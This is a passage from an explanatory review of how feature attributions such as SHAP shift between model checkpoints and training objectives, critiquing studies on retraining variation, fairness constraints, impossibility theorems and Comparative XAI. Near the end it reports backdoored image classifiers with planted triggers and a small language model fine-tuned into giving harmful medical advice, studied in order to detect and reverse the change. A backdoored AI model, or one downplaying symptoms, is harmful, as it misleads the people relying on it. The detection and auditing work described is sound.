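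They then varied other settings one at a time on HELOC, adding random noise to the training data to create the shifted version. Explanations changed more with a higher learning rate, slower learning-rate decay, smaller batches or more epochs for the first model. All four can let the two training runs diverge more. Halving the batch size doubles the number of updates per epoch, so its effect may come from the extra updates. A comparison between two objectives should therefore match the learning-rate schedule, the batch size and the number of updates.

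The retrained model's explanations were most similar to the first model's after about 20 epochs of retraining, whether the first model had trained for 20 epochs or 60. In the 60-epoch case, the similarity then declined. Explanations from the final checkpoints of two long runs may therefore differ more than those from earlier checkpoints.

For gradient-boosted trees, training length means the number of trees. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) simulated groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As a single model gained trees, the leading feature's share of its group's SHAP importance kept growing. The share stayed flat in an average of independent models with the same total number of trees. A late checkpoint can therefore show more concentrated importance than an early one merely because boosting reinforced an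 arbitrary early choice of feature.

Caraker and colleagues also compared feature rankings from repeated runs. When the features had a correlation of 0.9, the average Spearman correlation between runs was 0.938 for a model with about 15,000 trees and 0.958 for an ordinary tuned model. They attribute the difference to this reinforcement, but the large model was also less stable when the features were uncorrelated, at 0.955 against 0.972. The gap was 0.020 with correlated features and 0.017 without, so most of it must have another cause. The large model also had about 20% more prediction error, so the two models differed in accuracy as well as in their explanations.

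### KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad after retraining

Meyer and colleagues included KernelSHAP in a further comparison of retrained ReLU networks with a weight decay of 0.001. For each test input, they checked whether both models had the same three top features with the same signs. They compared KernelSHAP with plain gradients and with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input:

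| Dataset | Features | KernelSHAP | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 18 | 13% | 18% | 91% |
| HELOC | 23 | 19% | 7% | 90% |
| Adult | 6 | 65% | 62% | 96% |

Requiring all three top features and their signs to match is a strict test. On HELOC, KernelSHAP's top three shared an average of 64% of their features and signs, but all three matched for only 19% of inputs.

Meyer and colleagues didn't report how well two explanations of the same model agreed, so some of the disagreement may come from KernelSHAP's sampling error. With 18 features there are 262,144 subsets, and with 23 there are over 8 million, so KernelSHAP has to sample. Adult has only 64 subsets, few enough to evaluate in full, so the disagreement there more likely reflects retraining, unless the background rows also changed.

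SmoothGrad's high scores don't mean it describes the model more accurately, because averaging over a wide neighbourhood can remove both the details that differ between two models and the details that matter for a particular input. SHAP values are also small for features near their background means, so their ranking can easily change even if the ranking of the gradients doesn't.

### Delta-Audit and the effect of single settings

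Hemmat and Fatemi's Delta-Audit compares pairs of models that mostly differ in one setting. It covers 45 pairs, three for each combination of five model types and three datasets. It uses occlusion instead of SHAP, replacing each feature with its training average, and explains the score of the class that the later model predicts.

Let $\Delta\phi_j$ be the attribution shift and $\Delta f$ the change in the score. The Delta Conservation Error (DCE) measures whether the shifts add up to the change in the score:

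$$\text{DCE}=\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl|\sum_j\Delta\phi_j(x)-\Delta f(x)\Bigr|$$

Behaviour–Attribution Coupling (BAC) is the correlation, across inputs, between the total absolute shift $\sum_j|\Delta\phi_j|$ and the absolute change in the score $|\Delta f|$.

A nonzero DCE doesn't always indicate a faulty explanation. In the earlier example where training raises every applicant's log-odds by 0.5, every SHAP shift is correctly zero, but the DCE is 0.5. Logistic regression had an average DCE of 0.53 in the study. Because its score is linear, that error comes entirely from the change in the score at the baseline. For SHAP, the analyst should subtract the change in the base value from $\Delta f$ before computing the DCE.

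On the breast tumour data, switching logistic regression from L2 to L1 regularisation clearly changed the attributions, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.179 between the two models' attribution shares. Increasing the depth of gradient-boosted trees from three to five gave 0.357, the largest divergence in the study. The deeper trees had a BAC of only 0.35, so the size of the attribution shift was a poor guide to how much the score changed. On the Wine dataset, the same increase in depth had a BAC of 0.04.

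Hemmat and Fatemi suggest investigating updates with a divergence above 0.15, which would include both of these. But many of the tumour measurements are nearly duplicates, so the switch to L1 may mostly have moved attribution between features in the same correlated group. Adding up the attributions in each group before calculating the divergence would show whether it did.

Five "cosmetic" control pairs had a DCE of zero and identical top-ten features, but the two models in each pair appear to be identical. Three pairs used different search algorithms to find the same nearest neighbours. One changed a support vector machine's kernel width from "scale" to "auto", which are the same value when the features are standardised. The last pair compared random forests on Wine, which has 13 features. One considered $\sqrt{13}$ features at each split and the other $\log_2 13$, and both round down to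 3. The controls confirm that the code returns zero when nothing changes, but they don't show how the measures respond to a small, harmless change.

The same change of kernel width on Wine had a BAC of 0.956, and Hemmat and Fatemi listed it among the large structural changes. On standardised data, the two widths can differ only by rounding error. BAC is a correlation and ignores the size of differences, so a high BAC can come from differences too small to matter.

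### Inflated log-odds in Delta-Audit

The largest shifts in Delta-Audit are probably inflated. Random forests and nearest-neighbour models have no decision score, so Hemmat and Fatemi converted their probabilities to log-odds. Log-odds avoid the saturation of probabilities but become infinite at 0 and 1, and the study used a floor of $10^{-9}$ to keep them finite. A unanimous vote then scores far higher than a nearly unanimous one:

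| Votes for the class | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 neighbours | 1 | 20.7 |
| 9 of 10 neighbours | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| 100 of 100 trees | 1 | 20.7 |
| 99 of 100 trees | 0.99 | 4.6 |

One dissenting neighbour can lower the score by 18.5 when the number of neighbours goes from five to ten. The average total shift was 36.2 for forests and 19.4 for nearest neighbours, compared with 9.3 for boosted trees, 4.2 for logistic regression and 2.2 for support vector machines. Forests and nearest neighbours were also the only models that needed the conversion.

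Limiting a forest's trees to a depth of five produced the largest shift, 78.6 on the tumour data, with a BAC of 0.94. Fully grown trees often vote unanimously, while shallow trees give less extreme probabilities, so many inputs probably dropped from the ceiling of 20.7. The scores and attributions of those inputs would both change a lot, which could also explain the high BAC. Repeating the comparison with a less extreme floor, such as 0.01, would show how much of the result depends on the conversion.

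Every comparison also used a single random seed. On the tumour data, considering four features at each split instead of five moved the forest's attributions by 54.1. This change also alters the random choices made in building each tree, so a new seed alone might have had a similar effect.

### Penalising differences between resampled models

Matijevic and Yau tried to reduce retraining variation by penalising unstable predictions. Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, first trained 200 networks on bootstrap samples of the patients. They then trained a final network $f_\theta$ to fit the data while staying close to the predictions of those networks, $f_b$:

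$$\text{loss}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb{E}_b\bigl|\log f_b(x_i)-\log f_\theta(x_i)\bigr|$$

The penalty brought predictions closer to the bootstrap median without substantively changing how well the models ranked patients by risk. The average distance from the median fell from 0.059 to 0.019 for 30-day deaths after a heart attack (GUSTO-I dataset) and from 0.088 to 0.057 for coronary heart disease (Framingham dataset).

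Matijevic and Yau checked whether the penalty altered the explanations by correlating the SHAP values of the penalised and ordinary networks over all patients and features. The Spearman correlation was 0.862 on GUSTO-I and 0.923 on Framingham, although the abstract gives 0.894 and 0.965. On SUPPORT, a dataset of seriously ill hospital patients, it was only 0.529. The penalty may have had a large effect there, or two ordinary networks trained with different seeds might differ just as much.

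High correlations here would not show that the penalty stabilises SHAP values, because they compare one penalised model with one ordinary model. Testing this would require several penalised models, each trained on a different sample. Penalising predictions may also not be enough. The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ make identical predictions when the features are duplicates, so both receive the same penalty.

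An average of the bootstrap networks was even more stable than the penalised network, but Matijevic and Yau preferred the penalised network because the individual bootstrap networks used the features differently. On Framingham, systolic and diastolic blood pressure were the top two features in one network and near the bottom in others. But SHAP values are linear in the model, so the average model has a single, well-defined explanation, which is the average of its members' SHAP values. The spread across members also shows how much attributions vary with retraining, which cannot be measured from a single penalised network.

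### Adversarial training and attribution priors

Some objectives constrain attributions directly. Adversarial training changes each input by up to $\varepsilon$ per feature, in whichever way most increases the loss, and trains the model on the result. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, showed what this does to a linear classifier with labels $y=\pm1$ and a loss of the form $g(-y\,w\cdot x)$. The worst-case loss is

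$$g\bigl(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y\,w\cdot x\bigr)$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the L1 penalty from the duplicated-column example. Adversarial training therefore pushes the weights of weak features towards zero. It is also just as indifferent as an L1 penalty to how two duplicated features share the credit.

Chalasani and colleagues also proved that, for these models with a convex loss, the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty on integrated gradients. The penalty is the largest total absolute attribution that a change within the limit can produce when the loss is the output being explained. Adversarial training therefore penalises attributions, though it is usually used to protect against attacks.

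They tested whether the effect extends to deeper networks, using the Gini index to measure how concentrated the attributions were. The index is 0 when all features have equal attributions and approaches 1 when one feature has everything. These are the increases over ordinary training, with the loss of accuracy in brackets:

| Dataset | Model | Attribution method | Adversarial training | L1 penalty |
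|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Neural network | Deep SHAP | 0.06 (0.8 points) | 0.007 (0.4 points) |
| Fashion-MNIST | Neural network | Deep SHAP | 0.08 (4.7 points) | 0.003 (3.4 points) |
| Mushroom | Logistic regression | Integrated gradients | 0.06 (2.5 points) | 0.06 (2.6 points) |
| Spambase | Logistic regression | Integrated gradients | 0.17 (0.9 points) | 0.15 (0.1 points) |

For logistic regression, the two approaches had similar effects, as the formula suggests. For the image networks, only adversarial training concentrated the attributions noticeably. The Gini index doesn't identify which features gained attribution, so two adversarially trained models could have equally concentrated attributions on different pixels.

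Attribution priors add the constraint explicitly. Erion and colleagues trained networks to minimise the usual loss plus $\lambda\,\Omega(\Phi)$, where $\Phi$ contains the expected-gradients attributions and $\Omega$ penalises unwanted patterns. They tested three penalties:

- A smoothness penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels made the attribution maps of a CIFAR-10 network smoother. Accuracy fell from 93% to 85% on clean images, but was more than twice as high as the ordinary network's on very noisy ones.
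- A graph penalty encouraged related genes to have similar importance when predicting how leukaemia patients respond to drugs. It spread credit over related genes and improved the predictions.
- A sparsity penalty rewarded a high Gini index. With only 100 training patients, it gave more accurate predictions of ten-year survival than the other penalties in the comparison.

If the two duplicated columns were linked in the graph, the graph penalty would favour an equal split, as L2 does. The sparsity penalty would favour a single column, whereas L1 favours no particular split, so different seeds might settle on different columns.

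When a training objective rewards a pattern in the attributions, finding that pattern shows only that the optimisation worked. Erion and colleagues tested the graph penalty in a better way, by replacing the biological graph with a random one. The improvement in predictions disappeared, which is good evidence that the real graph contained useful information.

In *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models*, Saadallah (2025) trained LightGBM, a boosted tree model, with two penalties on its SHAP values. One discouraged spreading attributions over many features, and the other discouraged differences in attributions between inputs. On five classification datasets, the average entropy of the attributions fell from 1.83 to 1.65, but the stability score also fell, from 0.865 to 0.860. On five regression datasets, stability fell from 0.64 to 0.63.

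For a linear model, the second penalty unintentionally acts as a weighted L1 penalty on the coefficients. Its formula averages over all pairs of inputs, however different, although Saadallah describes it as making similar inputs have similar attributions. The difference between two inputs' attributions for feature $j$ is $\beta_j(x_{ij}-x_{i'j})$, so the penalty on each feature is $|\beta_j|$ times the average distance between inputs on that feature.

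### Fairness constraints

Fairness constraints restrict a model's predictions for different groups, which also changes its attributions. Suppose one group's average income is 1 unit higher than another's and its average savings are 2 units higher. If the model's log-odds equal income, the groups' average log-odds differ by 1. Changing the log-odds to $\text{income}-0.5\times\text{savings}$ removes the gap, because 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. Higher savings now lower the score, although the relationship between savings and repayment hasn't changed.

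This could explain why, in *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025), a constraint that equalised the rate of positive predictions across groups generally spread Shapley contributions over more features and occasionally made one negative. The analysis covered one random example in each setting, which is too few to tell how common such reversals are.

Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, provide a broader SHAP comparison. They trained four types of model with and without a constraint that true-positive and false-positive rates be similar for Black and non-Black people. The tasks were predicting urinary tract infections in children, reoffending (the COMPAS dataset) and major bleeding in heart patients. The Spearman correlations between the two feature rankings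 were:

| Model | Infection (7 features) | Reoffending (9 features) | Bleeding (210 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Anderson and Visweswaran's test can't support their conclusion that many of the rankings differ significantly. Its null hypothesis is that the two rankings are uncorrelated, and they treat a failure to reject it as evidence of a change. With seven features, swapping two pairs of neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.93, which they count as a significant difference because it doesn't pass their 0.001 threshold. They count a correlation of 0.76 as stable when there are 210 features, because it passes easily.

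Another, simpler explanation for the neural networks' low correlations is that the constraint made their predictions worse. On the infection data, the constrained network detected only 1% of infections, down from 52%, so it had almost stopped making positive predictions. On the reoffending data, accuracy fell from 74% to 65%. The study included no models retrained without the constraint, so even the smaller changes in ranking could come from retraining alone.

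A third fairness study, *An ExplainableFair Framework for Prediction of Substance Use Disorder Treatment Completion* (Lucas, Wang and colleagues, 2024), fine-tuned an already trained model, which makes the cause of the shift in attributions clearer. The model was a logistic regression that predicted which patients would leave treatment early, and the fine-tuning loss penalised differences in error rates between groups. Over ten train–test splits, the average racial gap in error rates fell from 0.073 to 0.030, with almost no change in the model's ability to rank patients. The five most important features stayed mostly the same, while the patient's living environment rose in the importance ranking.

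This study has no control run with the old loss, but that matters less for logistic regression than for a neural network. If the first model had already reached the minimum of its loss, more training with the same loss would have left it almost unchanged. The fairness loss is therefore the likely cause of the shift.

Lucas and colleagues compared only feature ranks, because they consider SHAP values from different models incomparable. The values can be subtracted if the models are explained with the same background data and the same output, and this would have shown the size of each change. Their written procedure also averages signed SHAP values. For a logistic regression explained in log-odds with the training data as background, that average is close to zero for every feature, so the published rankings presumably use absolute values.

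They interpret continuing care's drop in rank as a sign that the care on offer may help marginalised patients less. But the fairness loss rewards equal error rates, so a feature can lose weight because it makes those rates unequal, whatever its effect on recovery.

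## Testing whether a shift reflects changed behaviour

Even a shift that exceeds both the estimation error and the retraining variation can be a poor guide to how the model's behaviour has changed. In the earlier example, training turns $\frac12x_1+\frac12x_2$ into $x_1x_2$ without changing either feature's SHAP value at the input (1, 1), although the model's output at (1, 0) falls from ½ to 0.

Many pairs of models share SHAP values in this way. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that the SHAP values at one input give only $d$ equations for $2^d-1$ unknown expected outputs. With 10 features, that is 10 equations for 1,023 unknowns.

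### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, worked out what this means for someone who wants to predict a model's behaviour. Their results cover every attribution method with two properties:

- It is complete if the attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the background.
- It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

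Interventional SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but did not prove one.

The question is how the output changes when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its value in the input $x$. Suppose a user has two candidate answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls", and chooses between them using only the attributions. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct choice over all models that fit the first answer, and sensitivity the same for the second. The theorem states that

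$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss, with 50% for each, does just as well.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature varies continuously around $x$, with some of the background outside the range in question. The second is that the model class is rich enough to combine either behaviour near $x$ with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. Sufficiently large ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't.

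The proof constructs two models with opposite behaviour and the same attribution. Here is a simple case with one feature, a standardised income. The applicant's income is 0, the background is a single row with an income of 3, and the log-odds follow straight lines between these points:

| Income | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Later checkpoint | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

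Completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(0)-f(3)$, which is zero for both checkpoints. But a small raise helps the applicant at the earlier checkpoint and hurts them at the later one. Changing either model's output at 3 could change its attribution to any other value without affecting its behaviour near the applicant.

The same argument applies to attribution shifts, because a shift is the SHAP value of $f_B-f_A$. In the table, this difference is $-2x$ near the applicant, but its SHAP value is zero. The difference between two piecewise linear networks is also piecewise linear. If it could be any piecewise linear function, a zero shift could occur with any change in the local response, and a large shift could occur with no local change. A nonzero shift shows that the checkpoints respond differently to the feature somewhere, though possibly far from the applicant.

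This is a worst case, and a few hundred training steps can't turn a network into any other network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied averages over models. For $f(x)=ax^2-x$ at $x=1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, they calculate that the SHAP value and the slope have opposite signs at least 28% of the time. The result requires the average of $x^2$ over the background to be between ½ and 1. The proof also assumes that the average of $x$ is zero, a condition missing from the published statement. Without that condition, the 28% bound can fail. With a single background row at $x=0.9$, for example, the signs differ only about 1% of the time.

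Their experiments used ten networks for each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the model's output. They then tested how well the attributions predicted the direction of the effect (the recourse task) and whether it was large (the spurious-feature task). SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

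The recourse result arose partly because the experiment treated a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. In a linear model the attribution is $\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j)$, so a feature with a positive slope gets a negative attribution whenever its value is below average. The experiment's rule would therefore perform at chance even on linear models with symmetric data, although dividing the attribution by $x_j-\mu_j$ would recover the slope exactly. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives a nonlinear example, $x_1-x_2^2$ with $x_2=4$. The attribution of $x_2$ is −3 if the background is uniform between 2 and 5, and +12 if it is uniform between 2 and 8, but the slope at that point is −8 in both cases.

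Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without choosing a particular question. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it, where complexity is how well models in the set can fit random labels. SHAP is uninformative in this sense for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values at an input depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with it. A deep enough tree can produce any outputs on any other sample of points, using leaves too small to change those values. Explaining more inputs doesn't help in this worst case.

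SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth, but the theorem doesn't quantify how informative. It also gives little assurance about boosted ensembles, because a sum of many shallow trees can be equivalent to one very deep tree.

### Direct queries

These theorems limit what attributions alone can establish. Anyone who can run the model can often answer a narrow question directly, by changing the feature and looking at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues give a guarantee for this approach. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and the user tries $n$ random values within a distance $\delta$. The probability of detecting an effect of size $\varepsilon$ is

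$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and there are no false positives. With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five evaluations give a probability of 92%. For the difference between two such checkpoints, $L$ can be as high as 2, so the same formula requires 11 evaluations of each to exceed 90%.

The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, require roughly 20,000 evaluations. SHAP therefore remains useful for choosing which features to query.

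### Tests with known answers

Researchers have also tested explanation methods on models whose behaviour they already knew. The simplest test randomises a trained network's parameters. If the explanations look the same afterwards, they don't depend on what the network had learned. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on image heatmaps in 2018, and *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) cites their study among evaluations in which many methods failed basic tests of validity. In a checkpoint comparison, the analyst can compute SHAP attributions for a randomised copy of the later checkpoint, using the same settings. If the copy's attributions resemble the earlier checkpoint's as closely as the later checkpoint's own attributions do, the apparent stability probably comes from the inputs or the method.

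Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues (a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) in the training images for one class. To check whether a model relied on a cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as spurious if more than 85% of those images switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

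They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not SHAP. When the researchers knew the cue and explained images that contained it, these methods could reveal the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. When they explained ordinary images, as someone unaware of the cue would, the methods couldn't reliably separate spurious models from normal ones. The methods also sometimes highlighted a cue that the model didn't use. In a study with 200 participants, SmoothGrad didn't help people detect spurious models, even when they knew which cues to look for.

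Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain information that people can't see. They trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks for each cue and used heatmaps from 70 of each to train a classifier. Given heatmaps from the remaining networks, the classifier told the spurious ones from the normal ones with 72% to 83% accuracy for simple images of shapes, where chance is 50%. For images from the cue's own class with the cue removed, the accuracy was 84% to 90%. But the classifier had learned from dozens of networks with the same cue, so these results don't show that it could detect an unfamiliar cue.

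Denain and Steinhardt's design is closer to a comparison of training objectives. They compared 24 unusual image classifiers with 12 normal ones that differed from each other only in random seed. Their anomaly score is the average distance between an unusual model's explanation and the normal models' explanations, divided by the average distance among the normal models' explanations. It is therefore a ratio of attribution shift to retraining variation. An explanation method counted as detecting an unusual model if that model's score, averaged over 50 ordinary images, was higher than every normal model's score.

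They also tested whether the score was higher on the images where a model behaved unusually, such as those containing a backdoor trigger (a planted pattern that changes the prediction). The last column gives the probability that such an image scored higher than an ordinary one. These are the results for integrated gradients:

| Change to training | Models detected | Affected image scores higher |
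|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 1 of 6 | 94–99% |
| Class number printed on some or all images | 4 of 4 | 42–85% |
| One class missing | 0 of 3 | 46–61% |
| Faces blurred | 0 of 1 | 85% |

Integrated gradients missed five of the six backdoored models on ordinary images, but those models' explanations clearly stood out on images with the trigger. SHAP could also miss a large change if the probe set lacks the relevant cue, as in the planted-token experiment.

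A more recent paper, *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), evaluates FeatureSHAP, a SHAP-based method for coding models, by adding irrelevant material to the input and checking whether it receives a low attribution. Some of the additions are random noise and others resemble real features. A high attribution isn't necessarily an error, because a model may respond to material that should be irrelevant. Comparing the outputs with and without the material would show whether it does.

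None of these tests compares two checkpoints from one run, but an analyst can build a test that does. The lender, for example, could fine-tune a copy of the earlier checkpoint on data in which an otherwise useless field predicts repayment, then change that field's values to confirm that the copy now uses it. If the planned SHAP comparison doesn't show this shift, it would probably miss a similar real one. Repeating the test with fields that predict repayment less strongly shows how large a change must be for the comparison to detect it.

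### Testing a prediction on both checkpoints

To test whether a particular shift reflects changed behaviour, the analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Turn the shift into a prediction about outputs, such as "a higher credit score now raises the log-odds of approval by more than it used to".
2. Select new inputs that played no part in the SHAP comparison. The features with the largest shifts on the probe set are partly there by chance, so testing them on the same inputs would favour the prediction.
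3. Change the feature in these inputs, leave everything else alone, and record how much each checkpoint's output changes.
4. Do the same with a control feature whose attribution hardly shifted. If the later checkpoint has only become more confident, its response to the control feature will grow too.
5. Repeat the test on a placebo run, which starts from the earlier checkpoint and trains for the same number of steps without the new objective.

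This test separates the two functions at the start of the section. Lowering $x_1$ from 1 to 0 at the input (1, 1) reduces the output by ½ at the earlier checkpoint and by 1 at the later one. Delta-Audit's measure of behaviour coupling can't replace this kind of test, because it uses only unaltered inputs and provides no prediction about any single feature.

Suppose the lender's model takes income in tens of thousands, credit score in hundreds and job tenure in years. The background incomes are 2, 4, 6 and 12, the mean credit score is 7 and the mean tenure is 3. One applicant has an income of 4, a credit score of 5 and a tenure of 4.

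At the earlier checkpoint, each unit of income adds 0.4 to the log-odds. Fine-tuning with a new objective keeps this effect up to an income of 6 but removes it above that. It also doubles the credit coefficient from 0.2 to 0.4 and leaves the tenure coefficient at 0.1. The analyst knows none of this and sees only the following results:

| Feature | Earlier attribution | Later attribution | Effect of +1, earlier | Effect of +1, later | Effect of +1, placebo |
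|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.8 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Credit score | −0.4 | −0.8 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.25 |
| Job tenure (control) | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The attributions suggest that the applicant's credit score now matters more and their income less. The effect of a higher credit score has indeed doubled, but a raise from 40,000 to 50,000 helps this applicant as much as before. The income attribution shrank because the later checkpoint's output no longer rises with income above 60,000, which lowered income's average contribution over the background from 2.4 to 1.8. Testing a raise of 10,000 on other applicants would reveal this change. For someone who earns 80,000, it adds 0.4 at the earlier checkpoint and nothing at the later one.

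The placebo run shows that extra training alone would have raised the credit effect by 0.05, so the new objective accounts for 0.15 of the 0.20 increase. With real networks, one placebo run isn't enough, because results vary each time a model is retrained. Caraker and colleagues report that the most important feature changed between retrained models in 68% of 77 public datasets. The paired runs and permutation test described earlier apply here too, but they should compare the effect of the intervention instead of global importance.

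Like interventional SHAP, this test can create unrealistic inputs, but here the analyst chooses the change and can keep it small or adjust correlated features together.

### Rules and contrastive explanations

Another way to find changed behaviour is to describe the inputs on which two models disagree. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) proposed DeltaXplainer, which does this for binary classifiers. It labels each training example by whether the models' predictions differ, trains a decision tree on those labels, and turns each branch that predicts disagreement into a rule.

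In a simulated loan dataset, Rida and colleagues shifted age, salary and education in part of the data and retrained the model. DeltaXplainer produced four rules that together covered about 6% of the examples. All four applied only to salaries above about 170,825, and two required an age above 109 or 129. These ages are impossible, but they correctly identify the artificially shifted data.

The method works best when the change is large and concentrated. On ELEC2, a dataset commonly used to study changing data, Rida and colleagues compared random forests before and after three kinds of change. When each leaf of the tree had to contain at least 1% of the examples, the averages over ten runs were:

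| Change to the data | Number of rules | Disagreements found | Rule predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small random noise | 2.0 | 25% | 52% |
| Shuffled feature values | 30.3 | 51% | 57% |
| Large fixed shift | 7.5 | 82% | 86% |

Rules can identify a region, such as incomes above a threshold, that a global importance ranking would hide. But DeltaXplainer uses only predicted classes, so it would miss the change in the first section's lending example, where both checkpoints rejected the applicant. The rules also don't separate the effect of new data from ordinary retraining variation, so it helps to run the method on a placebo model as well.

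A contrastive explanation describes a change to the input that would lead to a different decision. *Position* (Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that compare such explanations across model updates. In the worked example, suppose the lender approves applicants with log-odds of at least zero, and the average log-odds are zero at both checkpoints. The applicant's log-odds are −1.1 at the earlier checkpoint and −0.9 at the later one. At the earlier checkpoint, they would have needed an income of 67,500 for approval. At the later one, no income would be high enough, but a credit score of 725 would be enough. Someone who saw only the income attribution shrink from −0.8 to −0.2 might have concluded that income was now less of an obstacle.

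### The Comparative XAI framework

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that developers should explain the difference between a language model before and after an update, rather than each version separately. They call this approach Comparative XAI, where XAI stands for explainable AI, and propose ten requirements in four groups:

- Comparability: measure both versions in the same way, locate the change in specific parts of the model, and focus on differences that accompany the change in behaviour.
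- Validity: check that the explanation survives paraphrased prompts and repeated runs, and use placebo controls to rule out general drift from training.
- Actionability: produce hypotheses that an intervention could refute, and identify something developers can change.
- Monitoring: find out when the change began, link every claim to its data and settings, and state whether the evidence is correlational or comes from an intervention.

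They consider feature attribution suited to only three of the ten: using the same measurement for both versions, focusing on relevant differences, and making clear, calibrated claims. These three do not include placebo controls or causal tests. They also describe attribution differences as "primarily correlational". This needs qualifying for interventional SHAP, which changes the model's inputs, but the link between a shift in attributions and a particular change in behaviour is still correlational.

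Their experiment used a version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and 24 layers. After fine-tuning on a narrow set of texts, the model gave harmful medical advice, such as playing down symptoms. Ciaperoni and colleagues compared it with the original in four steps:

1. They applied integrated gradients to 15 medical prompts, explaining the log-likelihood of the original model's answer. In the prompt they show, words such as "mild" and "headache" had higher attributions in the fine-tuned model.
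2. They compared the two models' internal activations on the same prompts. The activations were similar in the early layers and diverged in the last three, most of all in the third-to-last.
3. They replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at the third-to-last layer with the original model's while it generated an answer. The answers became more similar to the original model's.
4. They trained a linear classifier to tell the two models' answers apart from activations at that layer, and used it to find a direction to subtract during generation. In the example they show, the advice became more reasonable.

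The conclusion about "mild" and "headache" rests on attributions alone, because none of the later steps changed a word in a prompt. The attributions also explain the original model's safer answer. If they are signed, a higher value for "mild" means that the word supported that answer more strongly, which is hardly evidence that it encouraged harmful advice. Using SHAP to explain the difference between the log-likelihoods of a harmful and a safe answer would fit the question better.

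The conclusion that the models differ most in the late layers comes from comparing their activations. Interventions support only the claims that these activations affect the answers and that developers can use them to steer the model.

Even the interventions are less specific than they seem. After the replacement in step 3, the first 22 layers' contribution comes from the original model and only the last two layers are fine-tuned, so the answers would probably become more like the original's even if the third-to-last layer had no special role. Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend replacing activations elsewhere as a control and reversing the direction of the replacement, but they report neither. They also report no placebo fine-tuning, and they measured similarity to the original answers rather than the safety of the advice.

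The researchers could test the claim about "mild" directly using only new prompts. They could remove the word from each prompt and count how often each model recommends medical help with and without it. Removing "mild" can reasonably change the right advice, so the relevant result is whether the removal affects the fine-tuned model more than the original. An incidental word, such as "yesterday", could serve as the control, and a copy of the original model fine-tuned for the same number of steps on sound medical advice as the placebo.
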